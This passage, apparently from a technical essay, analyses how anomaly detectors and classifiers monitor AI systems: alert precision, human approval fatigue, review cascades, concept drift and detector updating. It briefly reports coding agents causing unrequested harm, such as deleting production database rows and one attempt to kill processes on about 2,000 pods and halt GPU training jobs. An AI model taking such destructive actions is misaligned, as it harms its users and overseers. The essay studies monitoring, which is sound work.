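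At a base rate of 0.076%, a detector with a detection rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1% would have a precision of 41%, much higher than at a base rate of one in 100,000. Premise 3 may therefore hold for a fairly common harm and fail for a rarer one, even with the same detector and error rates.

The measurements also have false positives. Suppose one message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis, and the measuring system finds all of these but also wrongly flags 0.05% of the others. The measured rate will then be about 0.06%, six times the true rate. OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change its figures significantly. Expert judgement also varies, and the clinicians who rated the model's replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

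The published figures for coding agents come from sessions that had already been flagged. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a review of sessions that the company's safety pipeline flagged in May and June 2026. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and in auto mode a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. A model graded each flagged session for serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database. It found such harm in 6.3% of the sessions in which users approved actions by hand and in 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures are closer to a measure of alert precision than of how often coding agents misbehave overall, and more than nine in ten of the flagged sessions contained no such harm.

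### False positive rates in production

Anthropic has also published error rates for the classifiers that screen its models' conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai, or about 19 conversations. If we treat 19 as a simple count, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.23% to 0.59%.

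Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran the version described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it would have refused 0.05% of that traffic. They compare this with the earlier 0.38%, but their table gives 0.073% for the previous generation of classifiers, so most of the apparent improvement depends on the choice of baseline.

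The 0.05% includes correct refusals, so the false positive rate can't be much above that and may be lower. This is very low by the standards of the network detectors. In the hypothetical service, a 0.05% refusal rate would still mean 5,000 refusals a day, at most 100 of them correct.

The figures for coding agents are higher. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the full system blocked 0.4% of benign actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls from the company's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. At the reported rates, half of the blocks would be correct only if about one action in 200 were dangerous. Anthropic does not report how many actions are dangerous.

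The measured false positive rate also depends on the choice of harmless test data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which describes monitors for Google's models, measures false positives separately on short prompts that tend to set off false alarms and on long samples of random traffic. The random traffic is used only in the final test, so the monitors can't have learned patterns specific to it during training or tuning.

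All of these systems either learned from labelled examples of harm or follow written instructions about it. An autoencoder trained only on normal data has neither, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to raise fewer false alarms.

### What people do with false alarms

Security teams have long worked with low precision. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres, the units that watch an organisation's networks, and interviewed 21. Of the 20 surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and two disagreed. The title comes from one analyst's estimate, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". The analyst added that the team still had to look at them all. Of two others who gave numbers, one found a real threat in about one alert in 100, and the other in 50 out of every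 200.

An earlier interview study had found that analysts did not see false positives as a significant problem. Alahmadi and colleagues think the disagreement is partly over what "false positive" means. Most alarms that analysts dismiss are what one analyst called benign triggers, which correctly detect what they were built to detect but have a legitimate explanation. For example, security tools keep flagging outdated versions of Java that companies have knowingly kept.

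Many other alarms in the interviews came from harmless but unusual events. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. Because "drop table" is also a database command that deletes data, every sale set off the alarm for SQL injection, an attack that smuggles database commands into a website. One team was alarmed when a customer's traffic disappeared on a Friday, then realised that the customer kept different working hours. Another team saw many unfamiliar network messages and eventually learned that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling anyone. In the last two cases, a detector of unusual traffic could be working perfectly and still waste the analysts' time.

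Only two of the 20 people surveyed used machine learning. One interviewee doubted that such tools could work by learning what is normal, because people don't do the same things every day. Analysts also said they lose respect for alarms that come without a reason, and an alarm based on reconstruction error would not give one.

The interviews covered only seven centres, mostly British and in the security industry. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, give actual alert counts from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Its network monitor raised 115.6 million alerts between 2018 and 2022, at 24,000 to 134,000 a day, for a security team of nine. From 2020 a router handled some alerts automatically. Without it, each team member would have faced more than 2,600 alerts a day, even at the low end of that range.

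Only 0.01% of the alerts were connected with successful attacks. At least 27% came from failed attacks, and 49% were benign triggers. The monitor's precision is therefore 0.01% or at least 27%, depending on whether a failed attack counts as a true positive. A company that monitors a chatbot has to make a similar choice when a user asks for malware and the model refuses, because the user meant harm but the output did none. Despite their number, the network alerts could not detect four of the 11 successful attacks in those years.

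Too many false alarms can also make people ignore a true one. Alahmadi and colleagues recount the 2013 theft of credit card data from the American retailer Target. A new $1.6 million detection system detected the malware, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm on to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The system could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had switched that function off. The researchers say this was not unusual, since most security centres don't trust their tools enough to let them act automatically.

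Something similar happens to people who supervise AI agents. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission requests. To test whether users were reading the requests, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

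The company was testing its own product, and the testers had none of their own code at stake, so real users may be more careful. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% happened within a single group of testers, and is what one would expect if people stop checking requests once almost every one turns out to be fine. Users can also pay attention when a request gives them something to think about. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval.

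### Costs and review budgets

Low precision can still be acceptable, because a false alarm may do much less damage than a missed harm. If a review costs $5 and the false positive rate is 1%, the hypothetical company spends about $5,600 reviewing about 1,100 alerts for every harmful output it finds. That is very little to spend on preventing a disaster, though far too much for catching a rude reply. Anthropic describes an incident in which Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of programs running on a cluster) and queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of GPUs.

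This argument is sound if the reviewers stay alert. If they recognise only one in 20 of the harmful outputs they review, as the testers did late in their sessions, each one they catch costs about $111,000. The total cost also matters, since 100,000 reviews cost $500,000 a day even if the money is well spent.

A company can instead make each false alarm less disruptive. When auto mode blocks an action, it tells the agent to look for a safer way, so a mistaken block usually leads to only one retry. Claude Code turns to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. This suits a coding agent, which can often reach its goal another way. It would help less when a chatbot refuses to answer someone's harmless question.

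The company could instead limit the workload by having its reviewers read only the 200 highest-scoring outputs each day. They would be able to keep up, but the false positive rate would be at most 0.002%, and the company can't tell from the detector's results at 1% how well it will do at that rate. If the 90 harmful outputs are spread evenly through the roughly 100,000 above the 1% threshold, the top 200 will contain one of them every five or six days. If the detector ranks harmful outputs first, the reviewers will see nearly all of them on the same day.

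With reconstruction error as the score, the top 200 may be full of rare languages, corrupted files and very long replies. A person who knew about the budget could also use it up by sending strange but harmless requests.

### Grouping by user or session

A harmful incident often leaves more than one trace. In November 2021, an attacker broke into a server at the supercomputing centre through a misconfigured database and used it to scan other machines and guess passwords. Yang and colleagues link about 1,100 alerts to this incident, nearly all about the same server. An analyst who grouped alerts by server could have investigated nearly all of them as a single case.

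Grouping messages by user also raises the base rate. In OpenAI's figures, signs of psychosis or mania are seven times as common among weekly users as among messages. But the detector has many chances to be wrong about each user. Suppose everyone sends 50 messages a week, about seven of an affected user's messages show such signs, and the detector catches 90% of these and flags 0.1% of other messages. About 8% of flagged messages are then true alerts. If the company flags every user with at least one flagged message, precision falls to 1.4%, because about 5% of unaffected users get a false alarm.

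Requiring repeated alerts reverses this. With a minimum of two flagged messages, precision is 37%, and with three it is 97%. These figures depend on false alarms being independent, but a user who writes unusually may set off the detector with every message. If all the false alarms came from 0.1% of users like this, precision would be about 41% whether the company required one, two or three alerts. That is still better than the 8% for single messages, but the remaining false alarms would affect the same people every week.

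Waiting for repeated alerts delays the response. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* calculates how long a security team should wait to act after a detector's signal. The best policy is difficult to implement, so the study also derives a simpler, short-sighted rule. In simulations, this rule did better than acting after a fixed number of signals. No such policy helps when the first harmful output does all the damage, as with a wrong dose of medicine. A person who misuses a model can also divide the work among several accounts to avoid repeated alerts on any one of them.

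### A second check

The most promising response is a cascade, in which a detector that needs little compute chooses which outputs get a more careful check. In the hypothetical service, the first stage flags about 100,000 harmless outputs and 90 harmful ones. Suppose a second check keeps 5% of the false alerts and 90% of the true ones. That leaves about 5,000 false alerts and 81 true ones. The workload falls by about 95%, but precision is still only 1.6%.

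Each check of this quality multiplies the ratio of true to false alerts by 18 (0.90 / 0.05). A third check just as good would leave 250 false alerts and 73 true ones, and a fourth would leave about 13 false and 66 true. Most alerts would be true after the fourth check, but the system would miss a third of the harmful outputs.

Real cascades can match the assumed figures. In auto mode, the first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons at length about whatever the first flagged. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of benign actions and both together blocked 0.4%, so the second stage kept about 5% of the false alerts. On the 52 real cases, the first stage alone missed 6.6% and both together missed 17%, so the second stage kept about 89% of the true alerts.

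The weapons classifiers by Cunningham and colleagues also work in two stages. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, passed about 5.5% of traffic to a separate language model. The final score combined the scores from both, and the system refused less than 1% of the traffic the probe had passed on. The cascade in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* has two thresholds, so the language model, which takes more compute, has to check only the outputs whose probe scores fall between them.

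An autoencoder could replace the probe in such a system, since a false positive rate of a few percent is tolerable in a first stage. The second check would have to recognise the harm. If it is a classifier trained on known harms, the cascade loses much of the advantage of benign-only training, which was to catch harms nobody had listed. A person or a general language model might recognise a new kind of harm if it is visible in the text.

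The second check reduces false alerts only if it makes different mistakes from the first stage. Suppose it flags 5% of all harmless outputs, including every one that the first stage flags. It then removes none of the false alerts, and the company is left with 100,000 of them and 81 true ones. Two autoencoders trained on the same conversations could easily behave like this, because both would reconstruct Faroese badly. The number of false alerts left depends on the share of the first stage's false alerts that the second check also flags, which a test of the second check on ordinary traffic doesn't measure.

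Giving two checks different inputs can make them less likely to share errors. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of the probe and an external classifier were less correlated than those of two external classifiers, and that combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining the two classifiers. They measured the correlation on attempts to get past the safeguards, so it is better evidence about shared misses than about shared false alarms. Different inputs aren't always necessary, however. Both stages of auto mode receive the same text, except for the final instruction. But a third check of this kind might add little, because in most of the remaining misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

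Human reviewers may tend to miss the same cases as the classifier. In the experiment with dangerous commands, the classifier missed 116, and the testers caught only six of these. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16.

A cascade also can't catch errors that its first stage misses. If the autoencoder reconstructs the reply with the tenfold dose as well as it reconstructs a correct one, the reply goes straight to the parent without reaching a second check that would have detected the error.

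## Concept drift and the cost of keeping the detector current

Premise 4, that all of this stays true as use changes, is hard to check on a fixed dataset because the changes that matter happen after data collection ends. Researchers call the general problem concept drift.

### Two ways for data to change

Let $P(x, y)$ be the probability that an item has the features $x$ and the label $y$, where the label is either normal or anomalous. It is the product of two factors:

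$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$$

Concept drift is a change over time in $P(x, y)$, the product of $P(x)$ and $P(y \mid x)$, so it can come from either factor or both. $P(x)$ describes which items turn up and how often. It changes if a chatbot company launches its service in the Faroe Islands. $P(y \mid x)$ describes how items with given features should be labelled. It changes if a company forbids its coding agent to delete old backups, which it used to allow, even though the agent's commands look the same.

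Han and colleagues define normality shift as a change in this distribution for normal data. They exclude changes in $P(x)$ alone because, they argue, these do not make a model perform worse. This seems wrong for a detector with a fixed threshold. Suppose it flags 60% of Faroese conversations and 0.1% of all others. If one conversation in 50,000 is in Faroese, the overall false positive rate is about 0.1%. If the share rises to one in 100, the rate rises to about 0.7%, although neither the detector nor the meaning of "harmful" has changed.

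Reconstruction error depends only on $x$, so a change in $P(y \mid x)$ alone does not affect it. The same commands get the same scores before and after the rule about backups changes, and no statistic computed from those scores can reveal the change.

### Old attacks and new habits

Malware classifiers go out of date quickly. Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, trained a classifier on one year of labelled apps, and its F1 score on new apps fell from 0.99 to 0.76 after six months. Over seven years, a classifier that nobody updated missed 38% of malware on average. Malware authors add functions, alter their apps to avoid detection and create new types of malware, and harmless apps also change with each release.

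An autoencoder trained only on benign data does not learn from known attacks, so it has no model of malware that can become outdated. Han and colleagues call such detectors immune to drift in abnormal behaviour, but concede that their performance depends in practice on what the anomalies are like. An attacker who begins to imitate normal traffic will lower the detection rate even if the normal traffic stays the same.

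Changes in normal behaviour do more damage to a detector trained only on benign data than to a classifier trained on both benign data and malware. The classifier may still label a new video editor harmless if it has little in common with malware. The benign-only detector measures only how far the editor is from the old normal data, and flags it if the distance is large enough. These changes can also hide attacks. When a company closes an office, logins from that office stop being normal, but the autoencoder still reconstructs them well, so it could miss an attack that uses one.

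Normal data can change a great deal. Han and colleagues examined traffic that Kyoto University collected from honeypots, decoy machines set up to attract attackers. UDP, one of the internet's basic protocols, carried about 1% of the traffic from 2006 to 2010, less than 0.2% from 2011 to 2013, and more than 85% in 2014 and 2015. In login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, one user had permission to log in to 45 destinations in the first week, 362 in the third and 42 in the fifth.

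### How OWAD updates a detector

Han and colleagues designed OWAD (Open-World Anomaly Detection) to keep such detectors current with as few labels as possible. It compares old items known to be normal with recent items, which may include attacks. Its four steps are calibration, a test for shift, selection of items to label, and a restricted update.

Calibration gives the scores a common meaning by replacing each one with its percentile among known normal scores. In Han and colleagues' example, normal items with scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 get calibrated scores of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Higher scores mean more normal here, so the detector flags items that score below the threshold. The calibrated score is then the false positive rate that would result from using the item's own raw score $f(x)$ as the threshold $T$:

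$$C(f(x)) = \text{FPR}_{T = f(x)}$$

The same method works in reverse for reconstruction error, where higher means less normal. OWAD fits a rising line of straight segments to these percentiles. Because the line never falls, calibration keeps items in the same order, but it spreads out bunched scores.

To test for a shift, OWAD sorts the calibrated scores of the old and recent items into two histograms. It measures the difference between them with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

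$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_k P_k \log\frac{P_k}{Q_k}$$

Here $P_k$ and $Q_k$ are the shares of each set that fall into bin $k$. The divergence is 0 if the histograms match. If $Q$ has half its items in each of two bins and $P$ has 90% in one and 10% in the other, the divergence is 0.37. Some difference will arise by chance, so OWAD pools the items and splits them at random into two new sets many times. The p-value is the share of these splits in which the two sets differ at least as much as the real ones do. Han and colleagues conclude that normality has shifted if the p-value is below 0.05.

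If it has, OWAD looks for a small group of recent items that explains the change. It gives every old and recent item a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights to minimise

$$L_{\text{acc}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{lab}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{det}}$$

$L_{\text{acc}}$ is the divergence between the recent histogram and one rebuilt from the weighted items. $L_{\text{lab}}$ is a penalty for dropping old items, which already have labels, and for keeping recent ones, which someone would have to label. $L_{\text{det}}$ is meant to push each weight close to 0 or 1, so that it's clear whether to keep or drop each item. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance, and an operator with little time for labelling can raise $\lambda_1$. In Han and colleagues' illustration with five old and five recent items, OWAD keeps three old ones and two recent ones. An analyst has to check only the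 two recent items and discards any that are attacks. The two old items that OWAD dropped are examples of what is no longer normal.

The last step retrains the detector on the items that remain, but makes some of its parameters expensive to change:

$$L'(\theta^*) = L(\theta^*) + \lambda_3 \sum_i \Omega_i\,(\theta^*_i - \theta_i)^2$$

$L$ is the detector's ordinary training loss, $\theta_i$ is the old value of parameter $i$, and $\theta^*_i$ is the new value. $\Omega_i$ measures how strongly the parameter affects the detector's output on old items, with low-weight items counting less towards $\Omega_i$. With $\lambda_3$ set to 1, moving a parameter by 0.1 adds 1 to the loss if $\Omega_i$ is 100, and 0.01 if $\Omega_i$ is 1. The detector therefore keeps what it learned from old behaviour that is still normal and can overwrite the rest.

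### Eighteen weeks on a power grid

Han and colleagues worked with a large Chinese electricity company to test OWAD on logs from the system that supervises and controls its grid. They collected tens of millions of log entries from more than 20 devices between October 2021 and February 2022. An analyst labelled the alerts, and the researchers reported false positives for three representative devices.

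| Device | Week 1 | Week 9 | Week 18, no update | Week 18, updated at week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 25 | 79 | Not updated |
| B | 45 | 1,027 | 1,678 | 154 |
| C | 68 | 3,071 | 3,103 | 98 |

On device B, false positives rose to 23 times their original number within nine weeks. If the device had also produced 45 true alerts every week, alert precision would have fallen from 50% to about 4%. The causes were ordinary. The number of users on device B and their use of a file transfer service had changed dramatically. Device C had a system update around week 9, and its services started in a different order after the reboot.

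The update at week 9 removed about 91% of the false positives that device B would otherwise have had in week 18, and 97% of those on device C. It also took little work. For one device, OWAD picked out about 200 log entries, some of them identical, and an operator labeled and explained them in about half an hour.

But the trial counted only false positives, because nobody knew which real anomalies the logs contained. The updated detector could have become worse at catching attacks without anyone noticing. The shift test also wasn't very sensitive. It found no shift on device A, even though false positives there had risen more than fivefold by week 18, from a low starting point.

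The trial is also not direct evidence about reconstruction error, because the company's detector was based on DeepLog, a network that predicts the next log entry and flags entries to which it gave a low probability. The autoencoder in the study was KitNET, the ensemble inside Kitsune, which Han and colleagues tested on the Kyoto traffic. When they ran the shift test on KitNET's uncalibrated reconstruction errors, it missed a real shift (p = 0.13). After calibration, the p-value was 0.00 for the same shift and 0.49 for a comparison with no shift. The test compared consecutive years, and they say normality changed relatively slowly from one year to the next, so raw errors might still reveal a more drastic change.

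KitNET itself performed much worse on later traffic. With OWAD, its AUROC was 0.88 on traffic from 2011 and 0.75 on traffic from 2013. The reported gains imply that without an update it would have been about 0.79 on the 2011 traffic and 0.53, barely better than chance, on the 2013 traffic.

### An attack or a harmless change

A rise in reconstruction error can mean either an attack or a harmless change, and Han and colleagues write that an anomaly detector can't distinguish the two without labels. On device B, the extra file transfers came from ordinary users, but an intruder copying the company's files to an outside server could have caused a similar rise in error.

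If the alarms on a device begin right after a scheduled update, the update is the likely cause. But an attacker who had tampered with the update would produce alarms at the same moment. The number of affected machines doesn't reliably separate harmless changes from attacks either, since a botnet can change the traffic of many devices at once. Eventually someone has to inspect and label some of the items.

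Raising the threshold avoids the labelling and reduces false alarms, but it also lowers the detection rate. In the diagonal example, suppose that normal pairs become noisier, and 99% of them now score under 2.5 instead of under 0.25. A new threshold of 2.5 brings the false positive rate back to 1%. But (4,1), which the old threshold would have caught, scores 2.25 and now passes.

### Retraining on a schedule or on a signal

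The simplest response is to retrain at regular intervals. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, tested this on 23,190 samples from five families of Android malware. They trained classifiers to tell the families apart, and split each family by date into batches of 50. A small neural network trained only on the first batch had an average accuracy of 0.82, compared with 0.97 when they retrained it on every batch.

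That is a large gain, but the test conditions favored the retrained network. It learned from the first 30 samples in each batch and then classified the other 20, so it always had labels for malware almost as recent as the malware in the test. A company that copied this schedule would have to label 60% of all new samples.

Berruz Chungata and colleagues then retrained the classifier only when they found signs of drift. Their best drift detector was a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of the samples in a batch. If the ratio of samples outside to inside changes by more than a set amount in a later batch, the system retrains the classifier. This drift check needs no labels. Accuracy was 0.95, with about 65% fewer retrainings than under the fixed schedule. The classifier needs new labels only when it retrains, so this would reduce labelling to about a fifth of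 all samples.

Berruz Chungata and colleagues tuned their classifiers on the test data, so, as they acknowledge, their results are an upper bound on performance. They also found good settings for the drift detectors by comparing test accuracies, which a company could not do in advance. All their samples were malware, so the study does not show how many harmless apps an updated detector would flag.

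When labels are scarce, ordinary retraining can help very little. Han and colleagues compared five approaches using DeepLog on 214 days of supercomputer logs. They updated each detector once, with labels for at most 30% of the recent data, and kept testing it as the logs changed. These are the results two periods after the update.

| Approach | False positives | Missed anomalies | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
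| No update | 6,585 | 39 | 0.42 |
| Retraining on old and new data | 6,213 | 28 | 0.43 |
| UNLEARN, an earlier incremental method | 7,369 | 26 | 0.39 |
| Transcendent, adapted for benign-only training | 3,237 | 106 | 0.58 |
| OWAD | 2,519 | 35 | 0.65 |

Retraining removed only 6% of the false positives. Han and colleagues argue that the old data dilutes the new and keeps outdated behaviour in the training set. In this experiment, for both retraining and UNLEARN, they labelled the items with scores closest to the threshold, which give little information about changes elsewhere in the data. OWAD did best overall, but it still left more than 2,500 false positives, and its designers ran the comparison.

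### Setting uncertain cases aside

Transcend, which Jordaney and colleagues published in 2017, rejects a classifier's least reliable decisions without changing the classifier. When the classifier labels an app as malware, Transcend calculates the share of known malware samples that fit the class at least as badly as the app does. If five of seven samples do, the share is 0.71 and Transcend accepts the decision. If the share is below a threshold for that class, the app goes to an analyst or to another detector.

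The original method retrained the classifier for every training sample. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending Transcend*, estimated that this would take 1.9 years of processor time on their dataset of about 259,000 Android apps. The successor method, Transcendent, can instead set aside one part of the training data for the comparison, which took 11.5 hours.

They also questioned the original paper's test, which simulated drift by joining two different malware collections. The features of training and test malware differed far more there than in apps that had evolved naturally, with a divergence of 697 compared with an average of 190. That would have made the drifting samples easier to spot.

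Rejection creates work because someone has to label the rejected apps. Barbero and colleagues chose thresholds that rejected less than 15% of apps in calibration, and they cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 samples a day. At a 15% rejection rate, that company could keep up with only about 530 incoming apps a day before a backlog formed. *DREAM* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2024) adds that rejection protects against immediate mistakes but offers limited resilience in the long term. Rejecting an app does not by itself update the classifier.

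For a benign-only detector, rejection adds even less. A classifier can label an item as malware, harmless or, with Transcend's help, uncertain. An autoencoder's alarm already means the item doesn't fit the training data, so there is no separate category of uncertain items to send to an analyst. In the supercomputer logs, the adapted version of Transcendent roughly halved the false positives, but it missed far more anomalies than the detector that was never updated.

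### Choosing what to label

In active learning, the system regularly picks a limited number of new samples for analysts to label, then retrains the classifier with the new labels. It often picks the samples about which the classifier is least certain.

Chen and colleagues tested a more elaborate rule on Android apps from 2012 to 2018. They trained a classifier on the 2012 apps, updated it with 200 new labels a month, and tested each update on the following month's apps. The best earlier method missed 14% of malware and flagged 0.86% of harmless apps, while theirs missed 9% and flagged 0.48%. Their method needed an eighth as many labels to match the earlier method's performance.

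Their rule uses an encoder that, like CADE's, is trained on pairs of samples. Unlike CADE's, it keeps different malware families fairly close together and pushes malware and harmless apps at least twice as far apart, so a new family should land nearer to other malware than to harmless apps. When most of the training data was harmless, CADE's encoder placed half the samples of one new family in or near the harmless region.

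To measure uncertainty, the system pairs a new app with many training samples and checks whether the distances between their encodings fit the classifier's predicted label. If the classifier labels an app harmless but its encoding is close to those of malware, most of the distances don't fit the label, and the app goes to an analyst. With this rule, the system found samples of the malware family that was causing the most missed detections, which the earlier method did not pick out.

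DREAM, the system by He and colleagues, chooses samples for review by giving the malware classifier both the original sample and an autoencoder's reconstruction of it, rather than by ranking samples on reconstruction error. If the classifier's predictions differ, the autoencoder's compressed code has lost something the classifier relies on, and the sample is probably drifting. Some numbers in the code represent named behaviours, such as remote control or stealthy downloading. Analysts can correct these as well as the family label, so each sample they review gives the system more information.

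DREAM helped most when labels were scarce. Compared with ordinary retraining, it raised F1 by 168% when analysts reviewed 10 samples, 22% when they reviewed 30, and 6% when they reviewed 100. The choice of samples matters less as analysts label more of them.

Active learning can also work with an autoencoder trained only on normal data. Analysts would review some of the high-scoring items and add the harmless ones to the training set. The detector would still need no harmful examples for training, but people who can recognise harm would have to keep reviewing items for as long as it is in use.

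The amount of labeling varies with the data. Han and colleagues judged that labels for 10% of the recent data were enough for KitNET, which meant 5,000 network connections once a year. At 80 labels a day, this would take more than two months, although a connection may take less time to judge than an app. The computation takes little time by comparison, since OWAD processed 100,000 samples in 116 seconds. With few labels, some of the methods that Han and colleagues compared did worse than leaving the detector unchanged.

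### Updating without labels

Li, Malialis and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling*, propose a system that needs no labels at all. It runs ten variational autoencoders, each of which regularly trains on a different amount of recent data, between 1,000 and 3,000 items. An item counts as an anomaly if at least one network gives it a loss more than one standard deviation above that network's recent average. (The loss is the reconstruction error plus a term that keeps the codes close to a standard bell curve.)

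Each network also has a drift detector, which compares the losses on about 200 recent items with those on about 200 older ones. It pools and ranks the losses, then tests whether the high ranks fall mostly in one group. A p-value below 0.01 triggers a warning, and the system starts saving incoming items. If all ten detectors give a p-value below 0.001, the system discards every network and trains new ones on the saved items.

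Li, Malialis and colleagues measured performance by the geometric mean of the detection rate and the share of normal items that pass. On forest cover data, the score was 0.31 for a network that was never updated, 0.68 with regular retraining, and 0.82 when drift detection was added to the retraining. On card transactions, the figures were 0.74, 0.81 and 0.82, so drift detection added very little.

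In two of their close-ups, performance dropped to zero between the drift and the alarm because the networks classified the new normal data as anomalies. It recovered once the new networks were in place. The gap was short in these tests, but the drift was abrupt, and a slower change could take longer to trigger the alarm.

The false positive rates are a bigger obstacle. Across the ten datasets, the full system flagged between 6% and 34% of normal items. On one set of handwritten digits, where 1% of items were anomalies, it caught 96% of the anomalies, but fewer than 3% of its alerts would have been correct.

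Li, Malialis and colleagues also say that the system can detect drift when only $P(y \mid x)$ changes, and they count three of their artificial datasets as examples. But about 99% of the items in these datasets were normal before and after the drift. When the normal region moved, most of the inputs must have moved with it, so $P(x)$ changed as well.

The system assumes that most of the recent data are normal, so it doesn't try to distinguish attacks from harmless changes. This assumption is usually true, but a long flood of hostile traffic could fill the saved items and become the new standard. Updating without labels always risks learning harmful data as normal. Chen and colleagues recount that DroidEvolver, an Android classifier that produced its own labels, quickly poisoned itself.

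### Forgetting

An update can also erase knowledge that is still useful. The Los Alamos user's list of permitted destinations, for example, grew and then shrank back within weeks. A detector that had fully adapted to the third week might have flagged the fifth week as another anomaly.

*Adaptive Model Pooling for Online Deep Anomaly Detection* (Yoon, Lee and colleagues, 2022) presents ARCUS, a system that handles concept drift by keeping several autoencoders. ARCUS compares each autoencoder's average error on the current batch with its average on the batch it last trained on, and gives more weight in the anomaly score to those where the two are close. If none fits well, ARCUS trains a new autoencoder and merges it with any that are very similar. An autoencoder that learned an old pattern can be used again if that pattern returns.

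In its original tests on ten datasets, ARCUS improved detection by up to 22% over versions of the same autoencoders that simply kept updating. Li, Malialis and colleagues compared ARCUS with their own system. ARCUS scored slightly higher on an artificial dataset in which an old pattern returned (0.88 compared with 0.87), but much lower on card transactions with recurring drift (0.62 compared with 0.82).

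Keeping too much old data is also a mistake. UNLEARN protects what a detector has learned without checking whether it still applies. On the Kyoto traffic from 2013, KitNET had an AUROC of 0.52 with UNLEARN and 0.75 with OWAD, which mainly protects what the detector learned from old behaviour that is still normal.

### What shifts normality in an AI system

None of these studies measured normality shift in a deployed AI system, and published measurements are hard to find. The likely causes are easier to identify, and some resemble what happened on the power grid.

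When a company replaces its model, all the replies can change at once, much as the order of services on device C changed after the reboot. The new replies could have higher reconstruction error just because they are longer or more detailed, even if they are no more harmful. Changing the system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation, can have the same effect.

New tools add steps that no earlier trajectory contained. Suppose 1% of a service's harmless outputs involve a new tool, and the detector flags half of those outputs. The false positive rate is then at least 0.5%. In a service with 10 million outputs a day, that one tool would cause about 50,000 false alerts a day.

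Drift from new users is more like the gradual change in device B. New users may write in other languages, ask for other kinds of help or use the system for longer. Some of their habits will also come and go. Homework questions may become rare in the summer and return in the autumn, so a detector that forgets quickly could raise many false alarms at the start of every school year.

Unlike the power grid's operators, a company controls many of these changes. Before releasing a new model, it can run a set of old prompts through the model, score the replies and adjust the threshold. It has less warning when outside developers connect their own tools or when users change their habits.

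Even with a planned update, higher scores could come from the new model's style or from a new fault, and a company that adjusted the threshold without reading the replies would not know which. A power grid operator needed half an hour to go through 200 log entries. Reading 200 conversations at five minutes each would take about 17 hours, and the company would have to repeat the work after every major change.

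## Scoring the text and actions of AI systems

A few researchers have tried reconstruction error directly on AI agents, using recorded, simulated or synthetic runs. One of the clearest attempts is Advani's Trajectory Guard, designed to check agents' plans in real time. Advani began with a much simpler detector, and how it failed is relevant to scoring text or actions.

### Averaging the steps

The first version turned each step of a plan into an embedding, averaged the embeddings and gave the average to one of several standard anomaly detectors. The best detector, a variational autoencoder, had an F1 of 0.69. A one-class support vector machine had 0.55. An isolation forest, which looks for points that a few random cuts can separate from the rest, had 0.53. The test contained 836 faulty plans and 1,000 good ones, so a detector that flagged every plan would have had an F1 of 0.63.

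Averaging hides a single bad step. In the diagonal example, suppose a plan has nine steps at (2,2) and one at (3,1). The bad step alone scores 1, but the average of all ten is (2.1, 1.9), which scores 0.01, well below a threshold of 0.25. One bad step among $n$ moves the average by only $1/n$ of its own deviation, and because the score is squared, it falls to $1/n^2$ of the bad step's own score. Averaging also loses the order of the steps. A plan to back up a database and then delete it has the same average as a plan to delete it and then back it up.

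### Rebuilding the sequence and matching the task

Trajectory Guard keeps the steps in order by encoding them with a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a summary forward. The encoder compresses the whole plan to 128 numbers, and a second recurrent network reconstructs the embedding of every step from them. A separate small network compresses the user's task to 128 numbers so that the system can compare the plan with the task.

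Training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{contrastive}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{reconstruction}}$$

The reconstruction loss is the usual mean squared error. The contrastive loss compares the distance $d$ between a task's code $v_t$ and the code of its own plan, $v_s$, with the distance to the code of some other task's plan, $v_{s'}$:

$$\max\big(0,\; d(v_t, v_s) - d(v_t, v_{s'}) + 1\big)$$

If a telecom task is 0.4 from its own plan and 0.9 from a plan for playing music, the loss is 0.5. It reaches zero once the wrong plan is at least 1 further away than the right one. Advani trained in batches of 16, so each task had 15 wrong plans for comparison, all of them good plans for other tasks. Training therefore needed no examples of bad plans. It used 5,752 good plans from two public collections, Galileo and AgentAlign. Steps in Galileo are short commands in plain language, while those in AgentAlign are structured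 tool calls.

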